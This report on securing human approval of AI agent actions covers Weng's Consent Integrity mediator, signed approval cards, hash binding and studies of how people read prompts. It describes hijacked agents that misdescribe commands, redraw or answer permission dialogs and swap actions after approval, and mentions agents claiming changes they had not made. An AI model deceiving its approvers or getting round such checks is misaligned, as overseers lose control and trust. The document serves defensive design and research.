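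Safe has since changed its server to reject any proposed transaction whose signature does not match its contents. An attacker who controls the web page could still display something false, so signers still need a device that shows the transaction in readable form. Rivas and colleagues suggest that Bybit could have used a simpler wallet program that allowed only plain transfers, which the device could have shown in full.

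### Why an agent's description is not evidence

Bybit's signers had a trusted path but not a readable display, and a typical agent dialog has neither. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, assumes the worst case, in which an attacker controls the agent's reasoning, tool calls, summaries and all terminal output. The attacker could gain this control through prompt injection, a malicious skill or a model with a backdoor.

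If an attacker controls the summary, the user cannot learn from it whether the action is safe, however carefully they read it, because the attacker can attach the same sentence to a harmless action or a harmful one. That is a strong assumption, but summaries can also be wrong when no attacker is involved. The agents in Gong and colleagues' study sometimes claimed changes they had not made.

Weng argues that agents are harder to secure than signatures. A hardware wallet gives the user a trusted device separate from the untrusted computer, but in an agent, the component that writes the description is the one under suspicion. Somebody therefore has to add a mediator, a separate program that observes the real action and describes it independently.

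Reviewers may also not understand the action they are shown. After the Bybit hack, Weng's view that a wallet transaction is easy to understand after light decoding seems too optimistic. A shell command is even harder to understand because it may be encoded, or it may run a script whose name gives no indication of its contents.

### The four conditions

Weng calls the missing property Consent Integrity. A system has it if every consequential action meets four conditions:

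1. **Truthful rendering.** The mediator computes the display from the action itself and never from the agent's account of it.
2. **Faithfulness.** The display includes the facts that matter for security, even if the command is encoded.
3. **Trusted path.** The agent can neither draw on the channel that carries the question and the answer, nor cover it, nor answer in the user's place.
4. **Binding.** No other action can run under the approval, a condition that needs machinery of its own.

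The facts in the second condition are network connections and their destinations, running code from the network, reading passwords or keys, irreversible deletion, gaining extra privileges, and writing outside the project's folder.

The conditions distinguish faults that otherwise look alike. Bybit's web page failed the first condition because what it displayed did not come from the transaction. The hardware wallets failed the second because they displayed the transaction without showing what it meant. Cursor's installation dialog also failed the second when it left out a command's arguments. OpenClaw's permission prompt failed the third because text from a tool could redraw it.

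No analyzer can fully meet the second condition, because some things, such as a compiled program, may be impossible to understand from outside. Weng therefore defines a weaker guarantee, relative to a particular analyzer. The mediator must report every relevant fact that the analyzer can soundly extract. If the analyzer cannot classify something, the mediator must mark it as high-risk or "uninspectable", meaning that its effects are unknown. The other three conditions do not change.

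The target is zero "silent approval bypasses", cases in which a dangerous action runs after approval although the mediator neither reported the danger nor marked the action. A dialog may show that a command could not be explained, but it must not present a dangerous command as safe.

An analyzer could literally satisfy the weaker guarantee without understanding any commands, by marking them all uninspectable. It would never cause a silent bypass, but nobody would want to use it. The definition is therefore useful only together with a count of needless prompts, which Weng's tests provide.

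### From command to dialog

Weng's mediator stands between the agent and the computer. The prototype, about 500 lines of Python, covers the middle of the process:

| Step | What happens | In the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | Every shell command, network request, file write and tool call goes through the mediator | Assumed |
| Simplify | The mediator removes padding and undoes encodings, one layer at a time | Built |
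| Extract facts | It looks for the six kinds of danger | Built |
| Follow references | If the command runs a local script, it reads the script too | Built |
| Track origins | It remembers which files the agent wrote, built or downloaded | Built |
| Sort | It lets actions it recognizes as harmless run without a prompt | Built |
| Ask | It displays its own findings, with the agent's words labeled as untrusted, over a trusted path | Display built, path assumed |
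| Bind | It compares the action about to run with the approved one | Built |

Suppose an agent asks to run a local Python script called `helper.py`. The command looks harmless, so the mediator opens the file. If the script uses only a limited set of safe operations, it runs without a prompt. If it contacts a server, the dialog shows which server. If it assembles new code while running, the mediator may be unable to determine the limits of its effects, in which case it marks the script uninspectable. If the agent downloaded the file earlier in the session, the dialog warns that the command runs code from the network, even though the command does not refer to the network.

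In Weng's worked example, the agent's description is "Apply the recommended editor settings". The mediator decodes one layer of the command and finds that it downloads and runs code. Its dialog shows that fact and the server's name first, with the actual command underneath.

Tracking where files came from reduces the number of approval prompts, because the mediator can reuse its decision about a file the agent just wrote. The method is imprecise, though, because it treats a program the agent built locally as inspectable even if the build tool pulled in third-party code that the mediator never examined.

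### Tests on abuses and ordinary commands

Weng tested the analyzer on two public collections written by other people. GTFOBins catalogs ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs, for example to read protected files or gain privileges. Weng turned its entries into 1,330 commands that run 478 programs. The other collection, tldr-pages, contains short examples of normal use. Weng took 28,798 commands for 6,503 tools from it.

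| Result | Abuses (GTFOBins) | Normal commands (tldr-pages) |
|---|---|---|
| Ran without a prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |
| Prompt with a specific danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Prompt because uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| All prompts | 90.0% | 95.9% |

The 90.0 percent figure overstates how well the analyzer recognizes danger. For about two thirds of the abuses it caught, it reported only that it could not determine what the command would do. It reported the same for most normal commands. Normal commands were slightly more likely than abuses to cause a prompt, so a prompt alone does not help the user identify an abuse. A specific warning is more useful because it appeared more than three times as often for abuses as for normal commands.

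The 10.0 percent silent-pass rate may overstate the danger. Of the 133 commands that passed silently, 85 wrote to scratch folders such as `/tmp`, and eight were harmless, such as creating a folder. Another 19 wrote project files that would matter only if a later step used them, and the mediator is supposed to catch that step. The remaining 21, or 1.6 percent of the whole catalog, were real gaps, such as editors and text viewers that can start other programs.

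### The list of trusted tools

All 133 silent passes involved a tool on the analyzer's trust list, the programs it may let through without a prompt. The list also caused most of the needless prompts, since 83.4 percent of the normal commands were uninspectable only because their tool was not on it.

Some text editors can also start other programs. If such an editor is on the list, everyday edits run without a prompt, but commands that abuse the editor may too. Leaving it off the list makes both cause a prompt. An empty list would let almost no abuse run without a prompt, but it would interrupt the user for almost every command, and a person who sees that many prompts will probably stop reading them. A long list would make the agent pleasant to use but let more abuse through. Weng concludes that a mediator that only examines commands before they run can balance interruptions against missed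 abuse but cannot minimize both.

Weng reduced silent passes from 15.0 to 10.0 percent by extending the prototype to detect writes outside the project, recognize more ways of reading passwords, and inspect commands nested in other commands. Weng expects that reducing them much further would require a mediator to monitor what a program does as it runs, for instance through its requests to the operating system.

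The 95.9 percent figure is probably too pessimistic for a normal working day. In tldr-pages, a command a developer types fifty times a day counts as much as one most people never use. A list covering a few dozen everyday tools might remove most prompts from a real session while barely changing the score on 6,503 tools. Weng did not test live sessions, so the size of that effect is unknown.

### Results that Weng discounts

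On Weng's own test set, the prototype explained 17 of 22 malicious cases and marked the other five uninspectable. It raised no false alarms on ten harmless workflows and blocked all three attempts to swap the action after approval. A comparison dialog that showed only the agent's description let all 22 malicious cases through.

Weng advises readers not to rely on these numbers, because the same person wrote the analyzer and the cases. An earlier version also scored zero silent passes on its own cases, yet it let through common abuses of trusted tools. The dialog used for comparison was deliberately weak. The GTFOBins result is better evidence but has some of the same problem, because Weng used the same catalog to make the improvement from 15.0 to 10.0 percent and to measure it.

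The unbuilt parts matter more than any of the percentages. If the agent has even one route to the network or the disk that avoids the mediator, it can act without asking for approval. If it can write on the screen where the dialog appears, it can change the findings the mediator displays. Weng acknowledges that the prototype assumes neither can happen. The prototype was also tested against a program imitating a hijacked agent, not a commercial product. The analyzer's average delay of 0.056 milliseconds excludes the unbuilt parts, which would account for most of the real delay.

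### The dispute over threat models

In 2025 the security company Checkmarx reported that a hijacked agent could get a harmful command approved by making the approval dialog look harmless. According to Weng, the vendors that received the report did not treat this as a vulnerability because it fell outside their current threat models, the lists of attacks a product is supposed to withstand. Microsoft had rejected the shortcut flaw on similar grounds, and so had most of the companies that LayerX contacted.

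Weng replies that the answer shows nobody had settled what an agent's approval dialog should guarantee, so vendors had no standard for judging the report. Consent Integrity is meant to supply one.

The vendors have a reasonable case, because an attacker who fully controls an agent on the user's machine may not need the dialog. Breckenridge and colleagues note that in many coding agents the approval is just a signal from code on the same computer, so an agent with enough access could send the signal itself or switch the dialog off. Correcting the dialog's text would not stop that agent, as Weng in effect concedes by relying on complete interception.

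Still, the exclusion leaves the dialog with little purpose. Users need to approve an action because the agent may be wrong about it, and an agent that is wrong about an action may also misdescribe it. Many misled agents will also have far less control than the agent in Weng's worst case, because they will have read one bad web page and will still go through the normal dialog. For these agents, showing the literal command instead of a summary is a real improvement, and it requires neither a sandbox nor a second device.

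### A gateway that writes the card

Kodathala and colleagues built the separate approval channel that Weng left for future work. The agent has to send every consequential tool call to a gateway on a different computer. The gateway translates the call into a standard description, stores that description and applies the user's policy. If the policy requires approval, the user's phone displays a card that is made from the stored description and never passes through the agent. A passkey on the phone then signs the card.

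The card's rules deal with many of the faults in earlier sections:

- It puts text values in quotation marks and states their type, so that different values cannot look the same.
- It makes unusual characters visible and replaces long runs of blanks with a marker that gives their number.
- It shortens long values, with a warning and a control that shows the rest.
- It names every recipient, account, address and file path in the title.
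- It keeps the agent's explanation folded away in a box marked untrusted.

In one test, a user asked an agent to email a weekly report to a manager, but the agent's actual call also blind-copied a stranger. The agent's description left out the stranger, while the approval card named both recipients. Fifteen language models judged each version as the approver, a role some products already give to a model. All 15 approved the email when shown the description and refused it when shown the card.

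Across 23 harmful requests, the models refused 30 percent of the time when they had only the agent's description and 98 percent when they had the card. With the card, they also refused 16 percent of the harmless requests, compared with none with the description. Most of those refusals occurred because the test material used placeholder text instead of real messages, and the models objected to sending it. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2 percent.

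No people took part, but the researchers also used simple programs that imitate human approvers. One program compared the display with the task, and attacks on it succeeded 54 percent of the time with the agent's description and 3 percent with the card. Another was written to accept the agent's explanation whenever it was visible. The card made no difference for that program until the researchers removed the explanation, which cut the rate from 54 to 5 percent. The explanation box did not mislead the language models. Whether it would mislead people is untested, so leaving it out seems safer for now.

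Attacks also succeeded more often against a card that showed only the payee and the amount, as many banking devices do, than against the full card. With a simulated approver that sometimes overlooks details, the rates were 20 percent and 6 percent. The shorter card had no field for an extra email recipient.

### Does the approval need another device?

Showing the card on a phone added no measurable protection over showing the same card on the agent's own computer. But Kodathala and colleagues never let the agent tamper with that computer's display, so the experiment could not have shown a benefit.

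Breckenridge and colleagues prove mathematically that no procedure can accept all genuine approvals and still reject forged ones if every message between a person and an online service passes through a machine the agent controls, and the person and the service share no secret beforehand. The agent receives everything the person receives, so it can work out what the person would send to approve an action and send it itself.

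A device outside the agent's reach solves the problem only if it has two kinds of protected connection. It must be able to show the person something the agent cannot read, or receive something from the person that the agent cannot forge. The same must hold between the device and the service. Several familiar methods fall short:

| Method | Trusted display | Input that software cannot fake | Proof that the key is in the device | Sufficient |
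|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message or email | No | No | No | No |
| Security key | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Typical app with an "approve" button | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ledger Stax or Flex, with a purpose-built app | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Countersign, the researchers' phone app | Yes, if the operating system is intact | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Countersign runs on ordinary Android phones and iPhones and requires a fingerprint or face scan for every approval. Its core is only roughly 800 lines of code on the server and 150 in each app. Its weak point is that the phone's operating system controls the screen. On Android, the service can request a fresh check of the phone from Google with each approval. Apple offers no equivalent check for a modified iPhone.

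Android used to have a stronger option called Android Protected Confirmation, which drew the question in secure hardware and signed it together with a record of what it had displayed, so neither the app nor the operating system could change it. Google deprecated it because few apps used it and it was expensive to maintain. Breckenridge and colleagues ask phone makers to bring back something similar.

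### Channels in released products

Some products already have parts of this. Kodathala and colleagues read OpenClaw's October 2026 code and report that its card for approving commands makes invisible characters visible and limits the length of the text. They also examined nine other toolkits for building agents. Those that pass on a call's arguments in structured form leave the display to the developer. The Model Context Protocol lets a server send the user a question through a form, but it forwards the server's wording unchanged. Its specification directs sensitive requests to a separate web page.

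Google's Agent Payments Protocol ties each payment to the merchant's identifier and calls for a trusted display, but its sample card shows a name the merchant chose, so two different merchants can look the same. World, a company that verifies its users are human, offers approval through its phone app. According to Breckenridge and colleagues, the app displays a description the agent wrote, so the separate device shows unreliable text.

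The opposite combination also fails, as it did for Bybit's signers, who were using Ledgers like the one in the table. Breckenridge and colleagues deliberately do not address how to word the question or whether the person understands it. They criticize Weng for assuming a trusted path, but they assume a readable message themselves.

Kodathala and colleagues' gateway has both a path and a readable card, and it avoids much of Weng's difficulty because each tool declares its arguments in advance. An email tool has a field for recipients, so the card can list them. A shell command has no such field, and when it contains another program, the card can show little more than that fact. Developers could therefore give agents dedicated tools for common jobs and keep the shell for the rest, much as Rivas and colleagues wanted Bybit to use a wallet that could only make transfers.

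## Keeping what was approved and what runs the same

An approval dialog can describe an action accurately and still mislead the user, because the action may change after the user clicks and before it runs. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. In the first section's notation, the screen truthfully shows *R(b)* and the user approves *b*, but *a* replaces *b* before the computer acts.

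### An approval tied to a name

Cursor, the code editor whose installation dialog left out a command's arguments, also had a flaw of this kind. A project file could list MCP servers, each with a name, a command and arguments, and Cursor asked the user to approve each server once. In *CVE-2025-54136*, Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) of the security company Check Point report that Cursor remembered only the name. If somebody later changed the command behind an approved name, Cursor ran the new command without asking.

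An attacker first needed permission to edit the file, either in the shared repository or on the user's machine. MITRE's public record, *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), lists a score of 7.2 out of 10 for the flaw. It also includes a note from CISA, dated August 4, 2025, that there was no known exploitation.

Check Point reported the problem on July 16, 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on July 29. The release notes did not mention the flaw, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to a server's entry, even an added space, made the dialog appear again.

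Version numbers have the same weakness as names, because the author chooses them and they don't show what the code contains. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, if a plugin's author sets a version number, users receive updates only when the author changes it.

### Binding step by step

Binding ties the approval to the action's contents instead of its name. Suppose an agent asks to run this command, which lists the files a cleanup script would delete but leaves them in place:

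`python3 tools/clean.py --dry-run build`

A mediator outside the agent's control can bind the approval in six steps:

1. It collects everything that determines what the command will do, including the contents of the script.
2. It writes these facts in a standard form, with the same fields in the same order every time.
3. It computes a hash of the standard form. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that give the same hash.
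4. It draws the dialog from the same facts and, if the user agrees, stores the hash with the approval.
5. Immediately before execution, it collects the facts again and recomputes the hash.
6. It runs the command if the two hashes match. Otherwise it refuses, and the agent has to ask again.

If the agent drops `--dry-run` or someone edits `clean.py` after the user approves the command, the hash changes and the command does not run.

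The standard form has to keep each argument separate. If it joined the arguments with spaces, a command to delete one file called `old notes` would have the same hash as a command to delete two files called `old` and `notes`.

If *N(a)* is the standard form of an action and *H* is the hash function, the mediator lets *a* run under the approval for *b* only when *H(N(a))* = *H(N(b))*. This protects the user only if actions with the same standard form also do the same thing. If *X(a)* is what *a* does, then *N(a)* = *N(b)* must imply *X(a)* = *X(b)*. When the standard form omits a detail that affects what an action does, two actions that do different things can have the same hash, even if the hash function is perfect.

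The Consent Integrity prototype rejected three swaps, which Weng presents as a demonstration that this check works correctly, not as a measurement. Any working hash comparison would reject a changed action, so the result does not estimate how often binding would stop real attacks.

Another program could still replace the script in the short gap between steps 5 and 6. The mediator can prevent this by making a private copy of the files, hashing the copy and running it. Some scripts look for other files in their own folder, so the mediator may have to copy the whole folder.

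### What the hash has to cover

The text of a command is only a small part of what determines its effect:

| What to record | How the same command could do something else |
|---|---|
| The program's full path and a hash of the program | The short name `python3` leads to a different program |
| Every argument, kept separate | A changed option turns a listing into a deletion |
| The working directory | `build` refers to a folder in another project |
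| Environment variables, the settings a program inherits | One of them changes where the system looks for programs |
| A hash of each script and configuration file the command uses | Someone edits the file but not the command |
| The resolved path of each file, after following all links | A link sends the command to a file elsewhere |

Flaws since fixed in Claude Code show why two of these matter. The Nixpkgs Security Tracker, which covers a large collection of Linux packages, lists one in how the agent checked changes of directory before writing to protected folders. Before version 2.0.57, the agent could create or modify files there without the user's confirmation. The file that a relative name refers to depends on the current directory, so checking one without the other can give the wrong result.

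The other flaw involved Yarn, a package manager for JavaScript. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59828* (2025) explains that with some versions of Yarn, asking for the version number could run code specified in the project's configuration files before the user had answered the dialog about whether to trust the folder. The command itself gave no sign that it would run the project's code, and a hash of the command alone would not have changed when the configuration did.

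In 2026 the security company Wiz reported that several coding assistants had shown a harmless file name for approval while a link led to a sensitive file elsewhere, and Amazon, Google and Cursor shipped fixes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*.

A mediator can follow each link to its end, then show and record the final path. A plugin format can also restrict where links lead. Agent Plugins 1.0 requires the final target to be inside the plugin's own folder, according to the documentation of Apache Magpie, a project that distributes agent skills. Magpie's smaller plugins do not meet this rule because they all link to one shared set of skills. For software that enforces it, the project offers a single large plugin without links. Having to use the large plugin seems a minor drawback if it gives the user a path they can rely on.

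Hashing every environment variable would cancel approvals unnecessarily, because some variables change with every session. The mediator can avoid this by starting each command with a small, fixed set of variables. For downloads, it can fetch and hash the file before asking whether to run it.

The mediator cannot keep the outside world from changing in the same way. An approved command to delete the oldest backup may delete a different one tomorrow, even if the command and its scripts stay the same. In such cases, the mediator should replace "the oldest" with the name of a specific backup before it asks for approval.

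Agents have a similar problem when they check a file or a server's reply and then act after it has changed. Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied this in *Mind the Gap*. On their 66 tasks, a combination of rewritten prompts, monitoring for changes and merged tool calls modestly reduced the rate of such flaws, from 12 to 8 percent. This is little evidence about human approvals, since the agent did the checking. Research on the problem is thin, and a 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, lists only this paper and one about browser agents on it.

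### Exact actions and equivalent ones

An agent can publish code with a shell command, a tool call or a click in a browser. Wang (2026) argues in *CAVA* that an approval or a rule tied to the text of one of these will miss the others. Wang proposes hashing a description of what the action means. Its fields include the program, the kind of operation, the systems the action touches, its target and whether anyone can undo it.

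This is a good basis for prohibitions, since a ban on publishing code should still apply if the agent words the command differently. It is less suited to approvals. If the mediator fails to recognize an equivalent command, the user only sees one more prompt, but if it gives two different actions the same fingerprint, one can run under the other's approval. Judging by Wang's main fields, two uploads to the same branch could share a fingerprint even if they contained different code, unless the additional metadata distinguished them.

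Wang's benchmark uses 384 variants of 96 scenarios to test whether the method keeps different operations separate, but Wang also chose the scenarios and compared the method only with simple text matching. For now, it seems safer to apply rules to the meaning of an action and approvals to its exact form.

Wang also treats an approval as a lease that covers one action for a limited time and expires if the target, policy, session or actor's identity changes. An exact hash alone does not enforce these limits. Without an expiry, an agent could repeat an approved payment every day, and the hash would match each time.

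### Plugins pinned to a reviewed commit

A plugin may stay installed for months, and its author can keep changing it. The security company AIR had earlier linked repository takeovers to 925 skills and 134,000 agents. Marketplaces guard against such changes by pinning, which means they review one commit and list the plugin with that commit's hash, a 40-character string that identifies a snapshot of the code. Later changes to the repository should then have no effect until somebody reviews them.

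In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reported that four major coding agents, Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and the Gemini CLI, did not complete this process. They requested the pinned commit but never compared its hash with the code on disk. The owner of a plugin's repository could therefore supply different code without breaking the hash, and the agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version.

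The fix corresponds to the last two steps of binding. After fetching the plugin, the agent reads the hash of the commit it actually has and stops if it differs from the pinned hash. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a one-line fix. Anthropic made it in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. As of September 21, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google did not plan one for the Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

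Trent (2026) reports in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that both agents with fixes update plugins automatically by default. Before the fixes, new code could therefore have replaced a plugin the user had installed long before, without another click.

AIR argues that no marketplace can fully solve this, because the agent does the fetching on the user's machine. The company sells its own plugin marketplace and says its customers were not affected, so it has an interest in the story. But the argument still holds, and the fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI support the finding.

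Even a verified pin covers only the files in that commit. If the plugin downloads a program when it runs, that program needs its own hash.

### From source code to executable

For compiled software, people review the source code, but computers run an executable that a compiler built from it. Verifying a commit does not show that the executable was built from that commit.

A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source, tools and instructions gets the same file, bit for bit. Many builds are not, because the compiler may insert the current time or the name of the builder's folder, or process files in whatever order the disk returns them. To make builds reproducible, projects keep these details constant and record which version of each tool they used. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, has worked on this since 2013.

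A user can then ask several independent parties to build the same source, and compare the hashes of their builds with the hash of the published executable. A match shows that the executable contains only what the stated source and tools produce. The comparison would expose an attacker who had broken into only the publisher's build machine. The method assumes that the other builders are independent, that their tools have not been compromised, and that they start from the source that people reviewed.

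That last assumption failed in the xz attack. Part of the backdoor's build instructions was in the release archive but not in the public repository, so someone who read every file in the repository would not have seen everything that Linux distributors compiled. A reproducible build from the archive would have reproduced the backdoor exactly. Only comparing the archive with the repository would have shown the difference, but such archives often contain extra generated files for harmless reasons.

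### Checking the compiler

If all the independent builders use the same corrupted compiler, their results will match and all of them will be malicious. Recompiling the compiler from clean source does not help, because the corrupted version can recognize its own source and put the malicious code back. Ken Thompson described this "trusting trust" attack in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) reports that he had also tried it on another group at Bell Labs, which never noticed.

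Wheeler's check has four steps. Call the suspect compiler *A*, its source code *s* and the second compiler *T*:

1. As a control, compile *s* with *A* and check that the result is identical to *A*. If it is not, the compiler cannot reproduce itself and the later comparison would mean little.
2. Compile *s* with *T*. The result is a new compiler, *B*. Its bits will usually differ from those of *A*, because *T* translates code in its own way, but it should behave as *s* prescribes.
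3. Compile *s* again, this time with *B*.
4. Compare the result of step 3 with *A*, bit for bit.

If neither *A* nor *B* is corrupted, they are translations of the same program and should produce the same output when they compile *s*. If *A* contains something that is not in *s*, the result of step 3 will lack it and the comparison will fail. The control cannot reveal this because a corrupted compiler may reproduce itself perfectly.

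A match shows that *s* accurately represents *A*, but not that *s* is harmless. The method assumes that *T* contains no attack that affects this result, that the compiler always produces the same output for the same input, and that the machine making the comparison is trustworthy. Wheeler notes that *T* can be very slow and may be malicious in other respects. A mismatch is weaker evidence than a match, because an ordinary compiler bug or a stray date in the output can also cause one.

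Outsiders can run the check after a compiler is released, and different people can use different second compilers. An attacker would then have to corrupt all of them in compatible ways. Wheeler points out that using an interpreted language such as Python does not avoid the problem, because the interpreter is itself an executable.

### Signed build provenance

Rebuilding software takes time, and few users will do it for every package. Signed build provenance offers a quicker check. The service that builds the software signs a statement listing the hash of the finished file, the source repository and commit, and the build instructions. These statements can use the in-toto format, and Sigstore can issue a short-lived signing certificate to the build service and record its signatures in a public log. npm has accepted provenance for JavaScript packages since 2023, and PyPI has accepted signed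 attestations for Python packages since 2024. Wang suggests the same kind of attestation for records of what an agent did and who approved it.

To use a provenance statement, the installer has to verify the signature, compare the hash in the statement with the hash of the file it received, and check that the repository and commit are the ones it expected. The last check is easy to forget, but the signature adds little if the installer has no expected source to compare with. An attacker can build a malicious package from a malicious repository and receive a valid statement that accurately records where the package came from.

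A valid statement shows what the build service reported, which could still be false if the service's operators were dishonest or someone had taken it over. SLSA, a widely used set of requirements for build security, addresses this risk in levels. The first requires only that provenance exist. The second requires a hosted build service to sign it, and the third requires the service to keep the signing key out of the build's reach, so that malicious build instructions cannot forge the statement.

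Provenance also makes reproducible builds easier to check, because it records the commit and build instructions that an independent builder needs. If the rebuilt file has the same hash, the user no longer has to rely on the build service alone.

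## What reviewers notice when the display is accurate

A signed, reproducible build delivers exactly the program that a reviewer approved, including any flaw the reviewer overlooked. Similarly, an accurate approval dialog doesn't ensure that people notice a problem. Weng left whether people understand an accurate dialog to future studies, and Kodathala and colleagues used simulated approvers instead of people. Research on code review, browser warnings and agent prompts provides better evidence of what people notice.

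### Security flaws in plain view

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues gave 146 people, more than half of them working developers, a Java change of about 140 lines to review online. The diff showed everything they needed to find its security flaw. For 80 reviewers, the flaw was a database query built from unchecked input, a well-known mistake called SQL injection. For the other 66, the program accepted a quantity without checking it, so a user could gain by entering a negative number. After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the change contained a vulnerability, without naming it, and let them look again.

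A second experiment, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), compared separate groups instead of giving the same reviewers a second look. Some of its 150 reviewers received ordinary instructions, and others learned at the start that the researchers were interested in security problems. The code wrote sensitive data to a log and protected passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm.

| Flaw | Found in an ordinary review | Found by reviewers told to think about security |
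|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (2021) | 52 of 80 | 65 of 80, including the first review |
| Unchecked quantity (2021) | 14 of 66 | 21 of 66, including the first review |
| Sensitive data in a log (2022) | 1 of 33 | 19 of 41 |
| MD5 for passwords (2022) | 7 of 33 | 25 of 41 |

Many reviewers who found a flaw only on the second look, after a warning, said they had first been checking whether the code was correct or well written. But 60 of the 146 reviewers in the first experiment still missed the flaw after the warning, often because they did not know enough about that kind of problem.

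Two more groups in the 2022 experiment received a security checklist as well as the instruction. Braz and colleagues had tailored one of the two checklists to the change. Neither group did significantly better than the group with only the instruction. One reviewer with a checklist still thought MD5 was a good choice.

A review site could therefore prompt reviewers to check security when a change affects passwords or an agent's settings. Prompting them on every change might work less well, since the participants saw the instruction only once. The participants were also volunteers reading unfamiliar code, and maintainers may be more careful with their own projects. None of the flaws involved deceptive characters, so the results do not show how reviewers would respond to a Unicode warning.

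### Browser warnings

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, measured how people responded to 25.4 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing sites and about a quarter of Chrome's. For certificate warnings, which appear when the browser cannot confirm a site's identity, the rates were 33.0 percent in Firefox and 70.2 percent in Chrome.

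The malware and phishing warnings were almost always right, but certificate warnings often came from a badly configured server. A warning about unterminated direction controls would be rare, but like the certificate warnings it would often be a false alarm, since nearly all the matches in GitHub's scan were false positives.

Akhawe and Felt also found signs that people pay less attention to warnings they see often. This habituation can carry over between messages that look alike, so a request to delete a database may get little attention if it appears in the same box as a hundred requests to list files. Technical skill may not help, since Linux users and people testing early browser versions, whom the researchers took to be more skilled, dismissed several kinds of warning more often than other users did.

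Users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6 percent of Chrome's certificate warnings. Opening a suspicious file in another editor, as GitHub's banners advise, takes more effort than clicking a help link. The warning itself therefore has to contain the important facts.

### What an approval rate shows

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives the figure as 97 percent and suggests that many users were clicking by reflex.

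That may be true, but we can't tell from the approval rate alone. Suppose 10 of an agent's 1,000 requests are harmful. A careful user refuses those 10 and another 20 that are harmless but unnecessary, while a careless user approves all 10 and refuses 30 harmless ones. Both users approve 97 percent of the requests.

The rate also depends on which prompts people see. Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who heeds a warning about one site but ignores warnings about another on nine visits. Firefox saves the exception for the second site, so it shows two warnings and the user dismisses half of them. Chrome does not save it, so it shows ten and the user dismisses 90 percent. Claude Code users can also turn off prompts for a shell command, and 62 percent have either done so or bypassed prompts altogether.

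Anthropic reports that users reject 3 percent of permission requests but 39 percent of plans. People seem to engage more with plans, though rejecting a plan can be a way of asking for a better one.

To measure attention, researchers have to know which requests are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study and replaced the text of one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

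These testers were not working on their own projects and knew they were being evaluated, so they may have assumed that nothing could go wrong. The fall from 17 to 5 percent is consistent with habituation, but it may also reflect that people who click quickly are more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt. Anthropic was also promoting an alternative to manual approval. Still, the prompt showed the dangerous command itself. Even if people working on their own projects caught three times as many such commands, they would miss more than half.

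### How developers describe their own habits

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of those who answered, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skimmed them and 20.6 percent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

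Developers who review code carefully may still approve an agent's actions with little scrutiny. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 percent often approved at least one of seven types of action without looking closely. The figure for the others was 67 percent, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

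Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. Developers who inspected diffs reported closer review of four types of action, including reading secrets and running destructive commands, but a survey cannot show whether the diffs made them more careful or careful people prefer diffs.

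### Stating the effect

An accurately displayed command may still give the user too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested four prompts on 80 volunteers, 20 per prompt. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file called `report.csv`, which looks fine unless the reviewer knows that the agent built it from raw invoices.

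| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

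The first two prompts did not show what the user had forbidden, and two thirds of the unsafe requests were wrong only because of earlier steps. Even an attentive reviewer would have had trouble recognizing many of these requests as unsafe, so the results partly reflect missing information. Displaying one action accurately is not enough if the harm depends on earlier steps.

Only the last two rows compare different presentations of the same facts. After adjustment, stating the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the 95 percent interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Putting the effect before the command is therefore a reasonable design choice, but the evidence for it is tentative. Stating the consequence made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of steps, where reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests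 with each prompt.

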